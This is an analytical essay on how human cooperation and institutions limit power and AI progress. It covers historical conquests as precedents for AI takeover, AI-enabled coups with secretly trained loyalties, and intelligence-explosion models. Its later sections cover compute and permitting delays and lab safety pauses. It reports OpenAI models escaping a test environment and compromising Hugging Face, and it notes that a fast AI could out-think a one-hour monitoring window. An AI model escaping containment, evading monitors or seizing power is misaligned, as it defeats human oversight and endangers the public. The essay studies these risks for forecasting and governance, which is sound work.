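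Robots have usually done worse than people at keeping workers going on a dull task. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, asked volunteers to change the extensions of computer files, supervised by either a human or the humanoid robot Pepper. If a volunteer paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to continue. Obedience was 75% under the human and 63% under the robot. According to SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss*, volunteers changed an average of 355 files for the human and 224 for the robot. The 37% drop in files is more useful for forecasting output than the 12-point drop in obedience.

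Studies conflict on whether people follow harmful orders from a machine as readily as from a human. In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated Milgram's set-up with a robot as the experimenter, and 90% of participants went to the end of the shock scale, the same share as with a human. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* reports four experiments with 1,701 people, who consistently followed unethical instructions less often from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The second finding is probably the better guide to workplaces. Volunteers in a university laboratory may assume that the researchers would not let a robot hurt anyone, but an employee whom software tells to mislead a customer has no such reassurance.

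Making an AI system seem more human may not make people more likely to comply. In experiments that Georgia Tech describes, humanlike AI influenced people's behaviour less than robotic AI did, and people who played a game against humanlike AI became less cooperative over time. Suri and colleagues found that people who felt closer to the rule-setter complied more, but the researchers did not try to create that closeness. HKUST's *AI managers may be efficient* (2025) concludes from studies with over 1,500 American employees that workers trust AI management less when they need empathy, such as during a personal crisis.

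Inside a firm, an AI manager also has the employer's authority behind it. Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) described AI outputs that everyone presumed correct, so following them became the default and departing from them was difficult. Workers had been able to negotiate exceptions with human managers. A forecaster can therefore expect employees to follow routine instructions from a company's AI system about as readily as they follow other company rules. None of these studies tested whether people would obey an AI system with no human institution behind it.

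### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups appear to have taken over large societies in the past without any accepted right to rule them. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three such cases to question the idea that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1515. Kokotajlo notes that he is not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail.

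Historians put much more weight on the people who fought beside the Europeans. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall emphasises that Cortés's indigenous allies, above all from the city-state of Tlaxcala, vastly outnumbered the Spaniards at the siege of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Smallpox had also killed thousands of the defenders, as Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* recounts. Pizarro arrived as a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother Huáscar was ending, and peoples who resented Inca rule joined him. Disease does not explain Afonso's success, but he too had local help from Timoji, a Hindu privateer who encouraged him to attack Goa and supplied ships and men.

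These cases are therefore poor evidence that a small force can do without other people's cooperation. But they also give little support to the sceptics, because the Tlaxcalans did not need to believe that Spain had a right to rule Mexico. They had been fighting the Aztecs for generations, and a shared enemy was reason enough to help. An AI system that offered one side in a conflict a decisive advantage might likewise find allies who did not believe in its legitimacy.

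The conquerors also worked to get standing of their own. When the governor of Cuba tried to cancel the expedition, Cortés's men founded a town, Veracruz, and its council appointed him captain in the king's name. The governor sent a larger force to arrest him in 1520, but Cortés defeated it and recruited most of its soldiers. The king made him governor in 1522. Pizarro's men installed a new emperor, Manco Inca, to rule through an authority people already recognised. This arrangement worked until Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged them in Cusco for months.

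Promised pay also does little to secure compliance when people expect the payer to lose power. The United States spent more than $80 billion on Afghanistan's security forces over two decades, and on paper they had about 300,000 members in 2021. The Taliban captured the first provincial capital on 6 August that year and entered Kabul nine days later. Many soldiers had gone unpaid, but they had also watched their American allies leave and neighbouring units surrender. Once they expected the government to fall, they had little reason to keep fighting for next month's wages.

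### What can be bought one act at a time

| Act | Whose agreement it needs | If they stop agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a parcel | One courier, once | The sender hires another |
| Buying a factory | The seller, once, and courts that go on recognising the sale | A former owner changes their mind too late |
| Running the factory | Staff and suppliers, every week | Production stops within days |
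| Collecting an income tax | Most taxpayers, and the officials who pursue the rest | The money to pay the officials runs out |
| Governing a city | Enough residents, officials and police, every day | Orders have no effect |

An AI system with money can buy the first two outright. It can run a factory for years by paying wages, because customers supply the money and each worker can be replaced. Taxation and government need standing consent, meaning that enough people keep following orders that nobody negotiated with them individually.

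Such consent can be grudging. A shopkeeper who despises the government but pays her taxes because everyone else does is still helping to keep it in power.

A useful check is whether people must keep cooperating after the first act. An official bribed to sign one permit is no longer needed once it is signed, and may regret signing without undoing it. A bribed general has to keep cooperating, and so do the colonels, who can see what the general was paid and ask for the same.

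### Machines in place of soldiers and officials

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back from using force, legislators voted to end martial law within about three hours, and Yoon gave way later that night. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where military rulers gave way when the rest of society stopped cooperating.

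Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer has to persuade people to do it. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law.
- Someone could secretly train a loyalty into systems that others then adopt.
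- A few people could have sole use of the AI systems that are best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

In the example of the hundred guards, the ruler could secure obedience by replacing only 41 of them with machines that always obeyed. Every human guard would then expect at least 41% obedience, which is above the 40% threshold, so the other 59 would obey out of self-interest even if they all hated the ruler. The figures are invented, but the example shows why forecasters should take the argument seriously before an army is fully robotic.

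One objection is that too few of these machines exist. Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) argues that AI helps autocrats watch people, but that autocrats still rely on human enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a good reason to doubt that robots will carry out a coup next year, but a weaker objection to Davidson and colleagues' argument, which concerns a time when machines can do the enforcing.

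Surveillance software also makes mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that a regime must choose how readily its software flags people as risky. If it wrongly flags 1% of a city of 10 million, it has 100,000 innocent people to investigate or alienate. If it flags fewer people, it misses more real opponents. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts adds that a censored society produces little of the dissent that software needs to learn from, so the software may fail in a crisis. She also accepts that AI could spare a government from relying on human informants, who have motives of their own. She and Jennifer Pan expect citizens to adapt as well, and doubt that anyone can yet say which side will gain more. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues also reject the assumption that AI simply favours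 autocracies in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (2026).

A ruler would also have to trust the machines. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" would not be real loyalty, because regimes could neither fully align autonomous AI systems nor punish them. That seems too strong, since a ruler only needs the systems to be reliable. But nobody can rehearse a coup under real conditions, and a system that obeyed in every exercise might not obey during the coup itself. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, points out that the leader could not easily use humans to check the AI systems during the attempt. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. That risk gives a prudent leader a reason to hesitate, but it is also a danger to everyone else.

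Developers could also build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose such "law-following AI" in contrast to "AI henchmen" that obey their principal regardless. These systems could refuse more dependably than humans, because a frightened conscript may shoot when a well-trained model would not. But thousands of soldiers each decide separately whether to obey, whereas copies of one model will probably all decide the same way, so whoever can retrain the model can remove every refusal at once. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several independent parties to oversee military AI systems, and governments to avoid relying on a single supplier.

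Even a ruler with obedient machines would need people for whatever the machines could not yet do. If robots could patrol the streets but not repair power lines, a strike by electricity workers could stop the robots from recharging. The ruler could threaten the workers, but they could then work slowly or make mistakes that only an engineer would notice.

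## Deciding whether the limits slow AI development or only its outside effects

A strike by electricity workers would stop both an AI laboratory and an army of robots, but few other outsiders could stop AI research this way. A drug trial needs approval from an ethics board and a prescription needs a doctor, whereas a company that finds a better way to train its next model can start using it immediately, without outside approval. A forecaster can therefore go wrong by assuming that slow institutions will hold back the research itself, or that fast research will change hospitals and courts equally fast.

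### Five inputs and who can withhold them

AI companies improve their models with better algorithms, computing power, data, money and staff.

| Input | What a company can do with what it has | Who can refuse it more |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Invent, test and adopt new methods | Hardly anyone, apart from holders of patents and trade secrets |
| Computing | Run what it likes on its own machines, and most things on rented ones | Chip makers, cloud firms, power companies, planners and export officials |
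| Data | Reuse what it holds, and generate more with its own models | Copyright owners, users and hired experts |
| Money | Spend its cash and revenue | Customers, investors and lenders |
| Staff | Reassign its people and its AI systems | Job candidates and immigration officials |

Algorithms depend least on other people. A training method that needs half the computing power works whether or not anyone recognises its inventor.

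AI companies depend on others more for data, but lacking permission to use it has so far led to expense more than delay. In June 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic's training of models on books was fair use, but that the company had no right to build a library of pirated copies. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, and it continued to release models.

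A leading AI company has also signed its leases and hired its researchers already. The AI systems that do research there use the company's standing, much as Steve uses Skyfall AI's, so routine laboratory work needs almost no new permission from outside.

### The software feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI systems did all of a company's AI research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software would let the same computers run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would then improve the software further. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

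The outcome depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Software "doubles" when the same computers can run twice as many equally useful AI researchers. If *r* is 1, each doubling needs twice as much work as the previous one, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes ten weeks and that researchers never get in one another's way.

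| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 weeks | 13.5 | 18.1 | 24.4 |
| 1 | 10 weeks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.4 | 10 weeks | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

The best data come from computer vision, where the research group Epoch estimated an *r* of about 1.4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) double this figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because computing for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains on ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because returns usually worsen over time.

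The result exceeds 1 by 0.2, which is less than any of those adjustments. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 to reflect the uncertainty, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the existing estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, and calls for targeted experiments instead.

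A value of *r* just above 1 would also accelerate progress only slowly. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and guess that full automation would immediately make this eight times faster, or about 11 days per doubling. With an *r* of 1.2 and an allowance for researchers duplicating one another's work, each doubling would then take only about 3% less time than the one before. In their central case, most of the speed therefore comes from the initial jump rather than the loop. They give a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

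Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles to a loop that is supposed to repeat every 11 days. The first is that training a new model can take months, though more efficient methods could also shorten the training. The second is that researchers need computers to test their ideas.

Both papers leave out institutional constraints. Eth and Davidson assume that social factors do not slow progress, and Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to check that a system is safe or to assess legal risk. They therefore estimate how fast the research could go if nobody with the power to stop it intervened.

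### Whether more researchers can replace more computers

If a kitchen with one oven hires nine more cooks, it will not bake ten times as much bread, though the cooks may find better ways to use the oven. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input can easily replace another and zero when it cannot replace it at all. A standard formula for progress with labour *L* and computing *C* is

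progress = (½*L*ᵃ + ½*C*ᵃ)¹ᐟᵃ, where *a* = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how much faster research becomes if labour increases and computing stays fixed.

| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times faster | 266 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No faster | No faster |

Davidson and Houlden assume a σ of 1. If the true value is 0.5, adding AI researchers without adding computers could at most double the pace of research, and outsiders who control chips and electricity would also control AI research.

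The evidence from 2025 was inconclusive. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gave about 2.6, which favours an intelligence explosion. Another, which accounted for the growing size of important experiments, gave roughly zero. In interviews for the AI 2027 scenario, AI researchers guessed that having only a tenth of their computing power would slow their work by just 40%, but probably few of them had tried it.

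Better evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, after it spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

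Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. A forecaster who relies on the absence of bottlenecks is therefore relying on METR's judgement, though METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

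If overall progress has doubled because of AI, researchers must have gained much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and that growth has not sped up. Software must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before.
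2. Software research needs both labour and computing for experiments. If they matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain needed today is perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits well. But people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the misjudgement is still a reason for caution about self-reports.

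In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) offers a different explanation. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers for experiments. Counting those computers separately cuts AI's share of the speed-up to under half. In the paper's formula, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. A tenfold gain in labour alone makes progress 3.5 times faster. If the company also doubles its research computing, a 5.7-fold gain in labour is enough for the same result.

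METR ruled out a related explanation, faster growth in the computing used for training. That finding does not cover the computers used for experiments, and the experience of a company that is buying more of them does not show how fast its research would go with a fixed number. The 2026 evidence makes it unlikely that limited computing had already stopped AI from speeding up research, but it does not show how soon a laboratory would feel the effect if deliveries of new chips stopped.

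### Chips, electricity and planning permission

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. The software loop can run inside one company's computers. Chip design can start there too, but someone has to manufacture the chips. Institutional limits constrain the third loop, because producing more chips takes factories, electricity and land.

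The table gives some recent durations. The figure for power stations comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the one for transformers from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, and the others from the companies concerned. The figures are one to three years old, so a judge should look for newer ones.

| Step | How long it took | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting 100,000 AI chips into an empty factory in Memphis | 122 days (2024) | The chip maker, the landlord and the power company |
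| Getting a large transformer | About two and a half years (2025) | A manufacturer with a full order book |
| Building a chip factory in Arizona | About three and a half years (2021 to 2024) | Officials at several levels, and makers of specialised equipment |
| Connecting a new American power station | About five years from application (2023) | The grid operator |
| Connecting a very large data centre in northern Virginia | Up to seven years (2024) | The local power company |

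Only part of each delay is institutional. Even if officials had approved the Arizona factory immediately, builders would still have needed a couple of years to build it. The wait for a grid connection is closer to being purely institutional, although the grid operator often has to build new lines as well.

Elon Musk's company xAI shows how a rich company can avoid waiting for a grid connection. For its Memphis project, it brought in gas turbines on trailers. Environmental groups complained that it was running them without the air permit they believed the law required, and the county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the computers started. The computers could run without the permit, but xAI risked a fine or an order to switch off.

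Local opposition can be harder to overcome. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks it, counted $64 billion of American data centres that residents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. But a company can usually try another county, so the total does not measure how much computing capacity the country lost.

A company's ability to spend also depends on other people's confidence in it. Fortune reported that a securities filing Anthropic made on 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. Suppliers accept such promises because Anthropic is a legal person they can sue and because they expect it to keep growing. Getting computing quickly can also be expensive. In the filing, Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567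 million mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

Suppose that computing normally doubles every year and software every six months, which is close to the rate Eth and Davidson estimate. Over two years, computing would contribute two doublings and software four, a 64-fold gain in total. If permits and power shortages stopped all growth in computing, software alone would still give a 16-fold gain. That is four doublings instead of six, so AI would progress at two-thirds of its usual pace, or less if the lack of new computers also slowed software research.

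The date of the forecast matters too. Companies that will switch on data centres in 2027 arranged most of the chips, land and electricity earlier, so a new two-year delay would barely change a forecast for next summer, but could easily invalidate a 2030 forecast that depends on ten times as many chips.

### When a laboratory stops its own research

People inside a company can also withhold permission. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs had to wait until the company moved them to more secure systems.

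OpenAI paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, this time on training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published that November, says that a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

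Under the August rules, monitoring software should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An AI system that thinks 30 times faster than a person, as Davidson and Houlden imagine, could do 30 hours of thinking in that hour.

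These controls slow AI development measurably, but only slightly. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and some research continued during them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for development. By Tadepalli's formula, losing that much computing would slow software progress by about 8%. If AI doubled the pace of development, the gain would outweigh both slowdowns several times over.

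OpenAI also gave itself permission to restart. Outsiders have more influence over whether a company releases a model than over whether it uses one internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company follows Californian and European law. Its risk processes apply to models OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases that involve AI systems escaping oversight. Axios describes the federal government's review process as voluntary, and the government has not published the details.

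Anthropic has also set itself a threshold, in its safety policy, for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. It would reach this threshold if AI plausibly doubled the fastest pace the company had previously sustained. Cotra thinks METR's figures put Anthropic past it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold restrains a company only if somebody acts when the company crosses it, and Anthropic may interpret its own figures differently.

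Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the leading companies to slow down together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If other laboratories did the same, a forecaster could observe a slowdown directly instead of inferring it from press releases.

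### When a company loses its standing

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is a test of what happens when a powerful institution withdraws its recognition. The designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

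The courts have disagreed. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

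Losing the Pentagon as a customer did not visibly slow the research. METR found that models improved twice as fast as before from October 2025 to October 2026, a period that includes months of the dispute. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion over about the same time. The company might have grown faster with the military's business, but its other customers kept paying, and it kept its chips and electricity.

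Losing a supplier can hurt a company much more than losing a customer. In May 2019, the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist, and the following year it stopped foreign factories that use American technology from making Huawei's chips. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. Although its engineers were as good as before, the company did not release a phone with an advanced chip made in China until August 2023. A claim that a government could stop an AI company should therefore specify what the government would withhold. A ban on new chips would probably slow the company within a year or two, while ordering cloud firms to cut off its access could stop it the same day.

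### What three forecasts assume about institutions

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply five days after METR published its findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

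Lifland and colleagues mostly extend recent trends, and their forecast dates range from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. They explicitly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they also call for one. If governments took their advice, the forecast could turn out wrong without having been unreasonable.

The group has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. But in August 2026, even with their most aggressive model, they put the chance of the acceleration they now believe had happened by November at less than 4%. Since one report moved their forecast this far, the next could move it back.

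Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to remain slow, and want them to. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say the world in 2027 will look much like the world in 2025. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they say a new technical breakthrough should not count against their view. As an example, they point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost.

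The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because AI that can do every office job could exist in December 2027 while most offices still employed the same people. Their main conflict is about research. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself, and that outside bottlenecks limit both building and using powerful systems. METR's findings are considerable evidence against the first claim. The second is plausible for an AI system that needs a new chip factory, but much less so for one a company can train on the computers it already has.

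The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, for reasons that have little to do with institutions. Harris's *Summary* gives four of them. Ideas get harder to find, one slow component can hold back the rest, physical and financial resources run short, and intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. For example, transistor counts rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

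Thorstad's best-known evidence supports him less than it appears to. Chip researchers became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the pace took about 18 times the effort, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. That ratio is far above the threshold of 1 in Eth and Davidson's model, so progress might have accelerated if better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers. The other reasons are harder to answer with this arithmetic, and the argument about slow components fits the evidence on chips and electricity well.

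| Forecast | What it assumes about institutions | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | They will not deliberately slow the research | Progress at Anthropic falls back to its old pace without a pause |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They will limit how quickly people use AI, and should | Hospitals or courts hand over major decisions within a year or two |
| Thorstad | Very little, since the limits lie mainly in ideas and resources | Progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of computers |

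### Whether better AI makes permission cheaper

Progress inside a laboratory could later reduce delays outside it. An AI system that understands a planning authority's rules can submit an application without mistakes. If each review takes six weeks and applicants typically need three attempts, getting it right the first time saves 12 weeks. Officials may also move faster when more is at stake, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines. Where anyone can check an answer by machine, as with a formal mathematical proof, people do not need to trust whoever produced it.

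But other applicants have AI too. Suppose a planning office can decide 100 applications a month, and AI makes applications so much easier to write that it starts receiving 150 instead of 100. The backlog grows by 50 a month, so after a year 600 applications are waiting and a new one waits six months for its turn. The office could use AI to review them, but only if the law and the officials allow it. Open-source projects faced the same pressure in 2026, and many responded by trusting strangers less.

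Greater capability can make people more cautious. OpenAI had a reason to add reviews that earlier models had not needed, because a newer model could break into other companies' computers. More capable AI therefore probably makes permission easier to get where people mainly fear mistakes, and harder to get where they fear what the system could do on purpose. Anyone who predicts that better models will end the delays in drug trials should specify which of these fears causes the delays.

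Rivalry between countries can also speed up AI development or slow it down. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. CSET (2025) reports that the US Department of Energy then planned nine supercomputers with technology companies at three national laboratories, including one with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and expected some to start operating as soon as 2026. A government is unlikely to delay approving a supercomputer that it wants and is providing the site for.

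The same rivalry led the United States to ban sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. It has since relaxed part of the policy, and in December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The rules have both tightened and loosened while the rivalry continued, so the rivalry alone is not enough to predict how they will change next.

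A government that badly wants AI may also demand more control over the companies that make it. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk, it wanted to use the company's models without Anthropic's conditions, not to stop the company from building better ones.
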